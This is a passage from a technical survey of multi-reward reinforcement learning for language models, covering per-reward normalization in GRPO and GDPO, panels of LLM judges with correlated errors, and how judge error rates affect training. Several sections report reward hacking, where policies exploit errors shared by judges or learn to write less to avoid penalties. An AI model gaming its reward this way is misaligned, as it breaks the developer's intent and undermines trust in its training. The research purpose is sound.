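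For mathematics, the team trained three models for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem, using the same correctness and length rewards as in the gating experiment. Across the three models and five tests, separate normalization gave higher accuracy than merged training in 10 of 15 comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same in one. It reduced the share of overlong answers in all 15. The largest gain in accuracy was on AIME, where DeepSeek-R1-1.5B scored 29.4 per cent with separate normalization and 23.1 per cent with merged training. The model had scored 29.8 per cent before training, so in this case separate normalization mostly prevented a loss. Merged training of this model became unstable after about 400 steps, when correctness began to fall and the longest answers grew sharply.

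For code, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems. With one reward for the share of tests passed and another for short, correct programs, separate normalization raised the pass rate on all four test sets by 1.1 to 3.3 points. When the team added a third reward for code that runs without errors, pass rates were almost the same under both procedures, but separate normalization produced fewer errors and fewer overlong answers on every test set.

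An independent comparison found a smaller difference. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder with seven rule-based rewards. The rewards covered steps from valid syntax to passing every test, as well as speed and similarity to a reference program. They measured the share of problems solved on the first attempt, averaged over four test sets.

| Model size (parameters) | Untrained | Merged | Separate |
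|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| 3 billion | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% |

Only the largest model benefited noticeably.

### Tests with judge rewards

The clearest test with judges is Apple's *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to describe images. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, split each caption into single claims and used them to compute two rewards. *Precision* is the share of claims that are true of the image and refer to something a person could point to. *Recall* is the share of a reference caption's claims that the new caption covers. The judge also rated the caption's clarity, fluency and coherence for a third reward.

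The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with equal weights and eight rollouts per image and compared the two procedures on three tests. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption helps answer questions about the image, and CapArena compares captions with other models' captions.

| Training | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
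| Merged | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Separate | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Merged training left the model worse on all three tests than it was before training. Ye and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's difficulty in learning from fine differences between several rewards. The length of the captions suggests a more specific explanation, that the policy may have learned to avoid mistakes by writing less. This apparently happened when the team kept separate normalization but removed the length penalty. Captions shrank to an average length of 81, and DCScore fell to 39.0.

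Ye and colleagues also prove that merging discards how a rollout's total is divided among the rewards. Suppose there are at least three rollouts, every reward varies within the group, and the scores of all rollouts but one are fixed. The remaining rollout's merged advantage then depends only on its total, because the average and spread are computed from totals alone. Separate normalization can give different advantages to combinations of scores with the same total, because it uses the average and spread of each reward.

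The paper illustrates this with two fixed rollouts that score (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). A third rollout that scores either (0.90, 0.30) or (0.30, 0.90) has a total of 1.20. Merging the rewards gives it an advantage of 1.12 in both cases. Keeping them separate gives it an advantage of 0.28 in the first case and 0.22 in the second.

The proposition establishes that separate normalization makes more distinctions, but not that those distinctions are right. A developer who sets equal weights has declared that (0.90, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.90) are equally good. Merging first keeps them tied, while separate normalization ranks the first higher only because of how the other two rollouts happened to score. The extra distinctions help if the weights were a rough guess or the rewards use scales that are hard to compare, but they are noise if the developer meant the weights literally.

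Other projects have used separate normalization with judges without testing the alternative. *DECOMPOSER* (Kim, Gandhi et al., 2026) trained models to turn recorded notes into short music programs. A rule measured how closely each program reproduced the notes, and a judge checked its readability against 12 yes-or-no criteria. With no weight on readability, the model transcribed the music note by note. Raising that weight made the programs more readable but less faithful, so the team could still use the weights to balance the two goals. They settled on 1.0 for faithfulness and 0.5 for readability. *APE* (2026) also uses GDPO, to train a model that rewrites prompts for image generators, with a judge scoring each image on several points.

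*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to act as a judge. The model writes a discussion between several imagined evaluators and then gives a verdict. Rule-based rewards score the correctness of the verdict, the quality and efficiency of the discussion, and the format. The team tested both procedures with fixed reward weights and with weights that rise when a reward is below its target and fall when it is above.

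| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| Merged, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| Separate, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| Merged, adaptive weights | 90.0% | 85.6% |
| Separate, adaptive weights | 91.3% | 87.5% |

Normalizing each reward separately improved accuracy by 1.0 to 2.3 points, and adapting the weights during training improved it by 1.6 to 2.6 points, so adapting the weights mattered at least as much as the order of the steps.

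### When weights lose their meaning

Normalizing each reward separately gives it an effective weight of wₖ/σₖ, so a reward that nearly every rollout earns can have more influence than the developer intended. Suppose a group has eight rollouts, with a weight of 1 for correctness and 0.8 for format. Four rollouts are correct, and one of those four has a formatting error.

| Rollouts | Merged advantage | Separate advantage |
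|---|---|---|
| Three correct, good format | 1.20 | 1.22 |
| One correct, bad format | −0.40 | −1.04 |
| Four wrong, good format | −0.80 | −0.65 |

Merging the rewards first ranks the correct but badly formatted answer above the wrong answers, as the weights imply. Normalizing them separately ranks that answer last because it was the only rollout that failed on format.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, make this criticism of GDPO and propose a correction. They multiply each weight by

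(1 − sₖ)^γ

where sₖ is the average of reward k over the training batch, rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest, and γ sets the strength of the correction. If the batch averages match the example, sₖ is 0.5 for correctness and 0.875 for format. With γ = 1 the weights become 0.5 and 0.1. The correct answer with bad formatting then gets 0.22 and the wrong answers −0.43, before GDPO's final rescaling.

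In mathematics experiments with two or three rule-based rewards, the correction improved accuracy over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, by up to 5 per cent on AIME. Each configuration had one training run and only four rollouts per problem, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also point out that a low average doesn't always mean the policy can still improve. For example, a judge that never gives full marks would keep a high weight long after the policy had reached the highest score that judge gives.

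Qian and colleagues describe what seems to be the opposite problem, that a reward at its ceiling contributes nothing and fixed weights do not transfer its influence to the harder rewards. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different groups. If the policy gets the format right 99 per cent of the time, about 92 per cent of groups of eight rollouts contain no formatting errors, and the format reward has no effect in those groups. In the other 8 per cent, its influence is as large as ever, and almost all of it falls on the one rollout with the error.

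Adding rewards also weakens each existing one. Suppose a developer uses K equally weighted, independent rewards that all vary within every group. The sum of the normalized scores has √K times the standard deviation of one score, and GDPO's batch-wise step divides the sum by its standard deviation. Each reward then has 1/√K of the effect it would have alone. With five rewards, the correctness reward keeps about 45% of its effect.

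*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, attributes a series of failures to this dilution. It describes four versions of separate normalization, the first with five rewards. None did better than the team's earlier method, which merged the rewards and gave the secondary ones only to correct answers. The paper recommends making secondary rewards conditional on correctness instead of normalizing them alongside the correctness reward. The evidence is weak, because the reward design changed from run to run and one run ended when it ran out of memory.

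Separate normalization and conditional rewards can also be used together, as GDPO's AIME results with a gated length reward showed. *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (Jiang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) combined them to train a model that transcribes documents, and reports that the combination consistently beat ordinary GRPO training.

### Noise from rewards that hardly vary

Separate normalization applies GRPO's division to every reward, so a reward that hardly varies can add mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a score as the answer's true quality plus an error. If true quality has variance s² within the group and the error has variance τ², the error's share of the variance in the normalized score is

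τ² / (s² + τ²)

Suppose a judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.05. If the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.2, the error accounts for 6 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores. Once the policy has improved and the standard deviation of true quality has fallen to 0.02, the error accounts for 86 per cent. Normalizing each reward separately gives these mostly random scores as much influence on the update as before, whereas merging the rewards first reduces their influence as their spread shrinks, provided the other rewards still vary.

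The researchers tested the division with a single reward. Removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers when the reward was a noisy score from a conventional reward model, but made little difference when it was a noise-free right-or-wrong reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related lower bound on the random error in the update for one prompt. The bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the bound.

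*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for dividing by the spread of a prompt's rewards. Its reasoning is that the variance of those rewards indicates how sharply the best update direction changes nearby, so the division adjusts the size of each step. In experiments on two sets of mathematics problems, the benefit was most consistent in the middle of training. Those problems have definite answers, so the result supports dividing when rewards are reliable but is weaker evidence for doing so with noisy judge scores.

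Merging has a noise problem of its own. The variance of the total is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of rewards, counting each reward's own variance. With two rewards and equal weights, it is

σ_R² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2 Cov(r₁, r₂)

If one reward tends to fall when the other rises, the covariance is negative and the spread of the totals can be close to zero. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives this as a reason for choosing GDPO. Precision and recall in image captions can behave this way, because a longer caption covers more and makes more mistakes:

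| Caption | Precision | Recall | Total | Merged advantage | Separate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 1.19 | −0.87 | −0.10 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.19 | −0.87 | −0.04 |

Merging turns a gap of 0.02 between totals into full-sized advantages. Separate normalization gives advantages close to zero, which is more sensible when four captions are about equally good. Separate normalization is therefore safer when two reliable rewards conflict, but merging is safer when one reward now varies only because of noise.

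A developer can reduce the noise under either procedure by adding a constant to the divisor, but this only helps if the constant is comparable in size to the noise. With a spread of 0.01, a constant of 0.05 makes the advantages one sixth as large, while a constant of 0.000001 leaves them almost unchanged.

*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) combines yes-or-no rubric verdicts with scores from a conventional reward model, which have very different ranges. To put them on a common scale, it measures the average and standard deviation of each reward once, at the start of training, and uses those figures throughout instead of each group's own spread. It also limits extreme values. As a result, a reward that later stops varying is not magnified before it is added to the total, and the developer's weights keep the same meaning from one group to the next.

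Hu and colleagues keep the weighted total and change only the divisor. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with the corresponding correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 whatever the scale of the rewards:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ_R) / √(Σ Σ ρₖₗ)

Here ρₖₗ is the correlation between rewards k and l in the group. The weights still determine the order of the rollouts, as they do under merging. A group with small differences in its totals usually gets a small update, although strongly opposed rewards still shrink the divisor. In the caption example, the advantages are 0.12 and −0.12 instead of 0.87 and −0.87. In the team's coding experiments, CorrGRPO had the highest average at all four model sizes, beating merged GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Those experiments didn't use judges, so they don't test how well CorrGRPO works with noisy judge scores.

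### Support in training libraries

Switching between the procedures takes little work. In TRL, a widely used open-source training library, a developer writes each reward as a function that takes a batch of answers and returns their scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with one function for correctness and one for format, weighted 1.0 and 0.5. The setting `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"` makes TRL normalize each function's scores before adding them. Liu and colleagues also list implementations for NVIDIA's NeMo-RL and for verl, which they used for their own experiments and Ye and colleagues used to build their captioning method.

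The more important decision is what to count as one reward function. Kim and colleagues averaged the judge's 12 readability verdicts into one score and normalized it separately from the rule-based score. If each criterion had been its own function, a rare verdict on a minor criterion would have had a large effect. For example, when no answer in a group of eight meets a criterion and the judge passes one by mistake, that answer's normalized score is 2.47. Fan and colleagues also found that equalizing the influence of rubric criteria made rankings worse, which is another reason to be cautious about separating them. Until someone tests the alternatives directly, a sensible default for judges is the arrangement in *DECOMPOSER*, which adds up the criteria within a rubric and separately normalizes only the few rewards that measure different things on different scales.

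## Do several judges on the same question beat one?

On a panel, every judge answers the same question about a response, such as whether it is correct. When their verdicts differ, at least one judge is wrong, and the developer combines the verdicts in the hope that the errors cancel. The criteria in a rubric cover different aspects of a response, so their verdicts can differ without any being wrong.

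### Ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose three judges estimate the probability that an answer is correct as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. A majority vote accepts the answer, because two of the three estimates are above 0.5. The mean is 0.63. Taking the minimum gives a reward of 0.2, since one low score is enough to keep the reward low. This makes it harder for a policy to earn a high reward by exploiting one lenient judge, but it also lets one mistaken judge penalize a good answer.

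An accuracy-weighted vote gives more weight to better judges, but the developer needs labelled examples to measure each judge's accuracy. The Dawid-Skene method (1979) works without labels. It takes the majority verdicts as provisional answers, estimates how often each judge departs from them, uses those error rates to revise the answers, and repeats until the results stabilize.

### The argument for a panel

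The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. If three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 per cent of the time. With nine judges the figure is 90 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as more join, provided each judge is right more often than not.

Judges are independent if knowing that one got an item wrong doesn't help predict whether another did too. If nine judges are each right 70 per cent of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70 per cent of the time.

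### Nine judges, two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this premise with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The main task was to decide whether a statement follows from a short text, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct.

For every pair of judges, Kohli measured the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both judges fail on exactly the same items. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the effective number of independent votes in a panel of k judges:

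k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation. It was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five judges already gave 1.96. As k grows the formula approaches 1/φ, so no number of similar judges could provide more than about 2.6 votes.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the panel would be if each judge kept its own error rates, adjusted for item difficulty, but made errors independently. The table adds two related datasets and RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers.

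| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main task) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel of nine judges was hardly better than its best member on MNLI and worse on the other three datasets. All nine were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9 per cent of the time. This may be partly because people themselves disagree on many of the items. But on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

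Choosing judges from different companies did little to help. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families, and the two judges with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering made their errors more alike, which reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes.

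More elaborate ways of combining the votes still left most of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent panel. Accuracy-weighted voting scored 72.2 per cent on MNLI, against 72.0 for a plain majority. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64 to 72 per cent, so four judges could never outweigh five, and the weights could only break ties. Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7 per cent. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 89.5 per cent and closed about 11 per cent of the gap. No other stable method closed more of the gap on any dataset. A method that also accounted for correlations between judges closed 21 per cent of it on RewardBench, but that method was unstable and did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI.

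A larger panel at Amazon had almost the same effective size. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked judges whether product listings supported statements such as "the color is silver". They used 21 judges, made by giving each of seven models three different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was worth 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36), or about 2.6 independent votes. Changing the model helped more than changing the prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 89.9 per cent for one model with three prompts.

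In this study, no single configuration beat the panel, whose majority vote matched 95.0 per cent of the final labels. But the comparison is biased towards the panel, because the team accepted a label without review whenever the panel agreed with it (89 per cent of items) and sent only the rest to experts.

### Finding the reliable judges without labels

The strongest results for panels come from a different task, in which a model writes many answers to a question and the panel picks one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for this called Weaver. It combined 33 verifiers, some judges and some conventional reward models, to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. On average, 87.7 per cent of the chosen answers were correct across several reasoning and mathematics tests, about the same as for OpenAI's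 more expensive o3-mini.

Weaver needs labels for only 1 per cent of the questions, because it estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. *FUSE*, by Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), uses the same principle with no labels at all. To see how this can work, write each verdict as +1 or −1 and suppose half the answers are correct. The covariance of two verifiers measures how far their verdicts rise and fall together. If their errors are independent, it equals (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies, averaged over right and wrong answers. With three verifiers, the accuracy of the first follows from the three covariances:

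(2a₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃

Three verifiers with accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have pairwise covariances of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so the first verifier's accuracy, a₁, is 0.9. This estimate requires no labeled answers.

The calculation goes wrong if two verifiers share errors. If shared errors raise the covariance of the first two from 0.48 to 0.60, the estimated accuracies become 0.95, 0.84 and 0.68. The method then overestimates the accuracy of the two that share errors and underestimates that of the independent one. FUSE reduces this problem by trying different cut-offs for turning each verifier's scores into yes or no, and keeping those that make the verifiers look most independent. It then uses the estimates to produce provisional labels, and fits weights for the original scores to those labels.

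Lee and colleagues tested both methods on Weaver's data, with 100 answers per question. Weaver had labels for 5 per cent of the questions. The table gives the share of questions for which each method chose a correct answer written by the 70B model.

| Test | Random choice | Best single verifier | Average of all scores | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 42.9% | 59.1% | 60.1% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
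| GPQA Diamond | 42.3% | 50.8% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 87.2% | 92.4% | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| MMLU | 82.6% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 85.6% | 87.0% | 90.2% | 91.4% |

Even the plain average beat the best single verifier on every test. When a weaker 8B model wrote the answers, the plain average beat the best single verifier on only one of the five tests, while FUSE and Weaver each beat it on four.

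*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) aims to correct errors that judges share. It treats the judges' scores as depending on several hidden factors, which are the answer's true quality and biases that affect many judges at once, such as a bias towards long answers. It estimates these factors from the correlations between judges and scores each answer on the quality factor alone. It normally takes the strongest shared factor to be quality, so it would fail if a shared bias affected the judges' scores more than quality did.

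With panels of 11 to 20 small models, CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets of numerical ratings. Its largest gain over majority voting was 26.8 per cent, on UltraFeedback, where it gained 9 per cent over a plain average. Results on yes-or-no and preference questions depended heavily on which of CARE's two versions the team used. On one preference dataset, one version was right 69.5 per cent of the time and the other 54.3 per cent, compared with 62.6 per cent for a majority vote. The main comparisons are with other ways of combining judges, so they don't show whether CARE beats the best single judge.

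### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the panel is compared with. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5 per cent accuracy on MNLI, so the panel beat its average member by 4.5 points but only matched its best one. A developer with no labelled data can't tell which judge is best, so for them the average judge is the relevant comparison. According to Kohli, an influential 2024 study that recommended panels of small models also compared them with the average judge.

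This doesn't explain why Weaver and FUSE also usually beat the best single verifier. Their panels were more varied and included conventional reward models, which may fail on different answers from prompted judges. Their verifiers also differed far more in quality than Kohli's closely matched judges, with success rates up to 37.5 points apart, so a weighting method could gain much more by favoring the better ones.

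Choosing among answers to one question also tolerates more error from the judges. A panel that is too harsh on all the answers still picks the right one if it ranks them correctly, whereas the same harshness would produce a wrong verdict in Kohli's test. GRPO is closer to choosing among answers, because it too depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare.

Two further tests by Lee and colleagues show how much the benefit of using several judges depends on the judges' errors. On 123 problems based on proposals for the International Mathematical Olympiad, nine judges had similar accuracy and nearly independent errors. Averaging their scores found a correct answer 63.8 per cent of the time, compared with 59.7 per cent for the best judge, and FUSE did no better than averaging. On 649 very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, averaging seven judges' scores found a correct answer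 51.4 per cent of the time, slightly worse than choosing at random. The best judge reached 53.5 per cent and FUSE 54.3. These margins are small, and averaging's lead over the best judge on the Olympiad problems is only about five questions.

### Panels as the reward

The first panels used in training consisted of conventional reward models. Coste et al. (2023) and Eisenstein et al. (2023) studied policies trained on the combined scores of several such models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarizes this work. Researchers combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. Panels often reduced reward hacking, especially when their members already differed before being trained as reward models, but policies could still exploit errors that all members shared.

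Afrin and Shihab explain why with the variance of the panel's average error. For J judges whose errors have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, it is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

which is σ² divided by the effective number of votes. At a correlation of 0.391, nine judges reduce the typical error by about a third, compared with two thirds if their errors were independent.

A penalty for disagreement cannot remove an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by 0.2, the scores are identical to those of an answer that really is 0.2 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. Detecting a shared error therefore requires an outside check or an extra assumption, such as CARE's assumption about the strongest factor.

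Two studies from late 2026 trained language models with panels of judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on medical and scientific rubrics. Each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. Their method, RaRE, combines two judges' ratings using a plain average with two changes.

RaRE gives less weight to an uncertain judge. It takes the probability the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5, computes the expected rating and its variance, and weights the judge by 1/(1 + variance). If one judge puts all its probability on 4 and the other splits it evenly between 2 and 4, their expected ratings are 4 and 3 and their weights are 1 and 0.5. The combined rating is 3.67, compared with an unweighted average of 3.5. RaRE also drops any rollout on which the judges strongly disagree, by giving it the group's average reward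 and therefore an advantage of zero.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, mean, disagreements dropped | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
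| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

Training on the plain mean of the judges' scores produced a worse policy than training on DeepSeek's scores alone. The full method scored 0.025 above the best single judge and still ranked first when a model from another family regraded the answers.

That lead may be no larger than the variation between training runs. The team measured disagreement as the gap between two ratings divided by the largest possible gap, and tried several thresholds with the Gemini and DeepSeek pair. With whole-number ratings on a five-point or ten-point scale, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 drop the same rollouts, yet the two resulting policies scored 0.301 and 0.330 on a subset of HealthBench. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, where the team did repeat the training five times, policies trained with RaRE scored 0.412 and those trained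 with the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) shows how an error shared by judges affects training. Yue and Vance trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges were small models from five developers, and the researchers made each one strict enough to accept only 35 per cent of the answers the policy gave before training.

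At that setting the judges tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Policies each trained with one of four judges learned to say "I don't know" to most such questions, including ones they had answered correctly before training. Llama said this for 89 to 98 per cent of the capitals it had known, depending on the judge, and Qwen for 53 to 82 per cent.

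A majority vote of all five judges, made equally strict, gave 95 per cent for Llama and 85 per cent for Qwen. The judges could not correct each other because they tended to reject the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three main judges also rejected it 76 to 88 per cent of the time. Training with the panel produced a worse Llama policy than training with any of the four judges alone, and a worse Qwen policy than training with three of them, as measured by the true reward on new questions.

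The panel also multiplies the number of judge calls, from up to 30,720 in one of these runs with a single judge to about 154,000 with five. A developer can check beforehand whether the extra calls are likely to help by having the candidate judges grade a small labelled sample. In Kohli's data, about 200 items were enough for a stable estimate of the effective number of votes. The developer can use the same labels to identify the best single judge, which the panel has to beat.

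## What do a judge's mistakes do to the model being trained?

A judge that answers yes or no can wrongly accept a bad answer (a *false positive*) or wrongly reject a good one (a *false negative*). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers it accepts, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of good answers it rejects.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such errors. They concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can learn to produce the answers the verifier wrongly accepts. When the policy can't, simple arithmetic explains much of what happens.

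### The signal factor

Let r* be the reward from a perfect verifier, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer earns 1 unless the judge rejects it, so its average reward is 1 − FNR. A wrong answer earns 1 only if the judge accepts it by mistake, so its average reward is FPR. One formula covers both cases:

E[r] = FPR + J r*

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

The FPR term is the same for every answer in the group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. On average, this leaves J times the difference that a perfect verifier would have produced, where J is the *signal factor*, known in statistics as Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that tosses a coin. For yes-or-no verdicts, J equals the reward gain that Fan and colleagues measured for each rubric criterion.

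Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Its J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, is about 0.50, so about half of the signal remains. On the same problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of correct ones, so its J is about 0.90.

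J can differ greatly from accuracy. If a policy is right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts everything is 90 per cent accurate but has a J of 0.

The formula is exact when GRPO only subtracts the average. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that dividing by the spread changes the surviving share of the update to

J × σ / σ_noisy

where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ_noisy that of the judge's rewards. For the MATH-500 verifier and large groups, this gives:

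| Share of answers that are correct | σ | σ_noisy | Share of the update that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.48 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 28% |

The judge's errors therefore weaken learning most on questions that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right.

### What J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used J to predict the course of training. In their simplest model, p is the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a question, and it changes at the rate

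dp/dt = −η (J / σ_noisy) [p(1 − p)]²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, training produces no systematic change, and if it is below zero, wrong answers take over. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps, but in this model the policy still ends up as accurate as it would with a perfect verifier.

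The prediction of equal final accuracy fails when the developer also penalizes the model for drifting from its original version. A noisy judge weakens the reward but not the penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the model then settles at a lower accuracy, however long it trains.

All these results assume that the judge's errors are *random*, meaning that they depend only on whether the answer is correct. An error is *systematic* if it depends on something else about the question or the answer, such as a particular word. A systematic false positive is *exploitable* if the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it.

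### Experiments with random errors

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changed the test suite's verdicts. The table shows the share of held-out problems that the trained model solved on the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 12.8% |
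| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results rank in the same order as J and change sharply around J = 0. At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues warn developers that false positives are especially dangerous.

Going by the paper's own formula, which kind of random error does more harm seems to depend on how good the policy is. The expected gap between the advantages of correct and wrong answers is J/σ_noisy. When 12.8 per cent of answers are correct, the gap is 1.56 for the judge with only false negatives and 0.68 for the judge with only false positives. The first judge gives out few rewards, so their spread, σ_noisy, is small, and dividing by it makes each reward count for more. The difference between the judges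 is smaller in groups of eight. When 95 per cent of answers are correct, the gaps are 0.66 and 2.47 respectively, so false negatives become more harmful.

No noisy run caught up with the clean one in the 1,410 steps of training, so the experiment supports the predicted direction but not the prediction that the runs would end up equal. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether extra computation closes the gap by training two small Qwen2.5 models on grade-school mathematics with injected errors and increasing the number of rollouts per question. The gap in accuracy persisted even with much more computation. Sampling more rollouts isn't the same as training for more steps, but the result suggests that more computation may not make up for a noisy judge.

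A more optimistic result comes from Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per group. With probability p, they inverted every test result in a group, which reverses the sign of every advantage. The average advantage is then

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

and 1 − 2p is J, because both error rates equal p. Late in training, the policy's score on held-out problems was within 1 point of the clean run at every tested rate up to 20 per cent. It was about 2 points lower at 30 per cent, where J is 0.4. At 40 per cent, the best score fell by 8 points. With only a few runs at each rate and 90 test problems, the losses could be larger. The 95 per cent interval at a rate of 20 per cent runs from 2.9 points worse than the clean run to 1.8 points better.

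Inverting a whole group is a mild kind of error, because most groups remain completely correct. Inverting the results of individual answers at a rate of 10 per cent gave a best policy score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group inversions at the same rate and 0.900 with no errors. J is 0.8 in both noisy cases, but individual errors change the ranking of answers within a group. A judge that reads each answer separately can make such errors, so 0.864 is the more relevant figure, although it comes from only two runs.

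Policies also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that inverted the rewards on 40 per cent of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, against 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30 per cent inverted, although the value of J at that noise level implies only slower learning.

### When the error is the same every time

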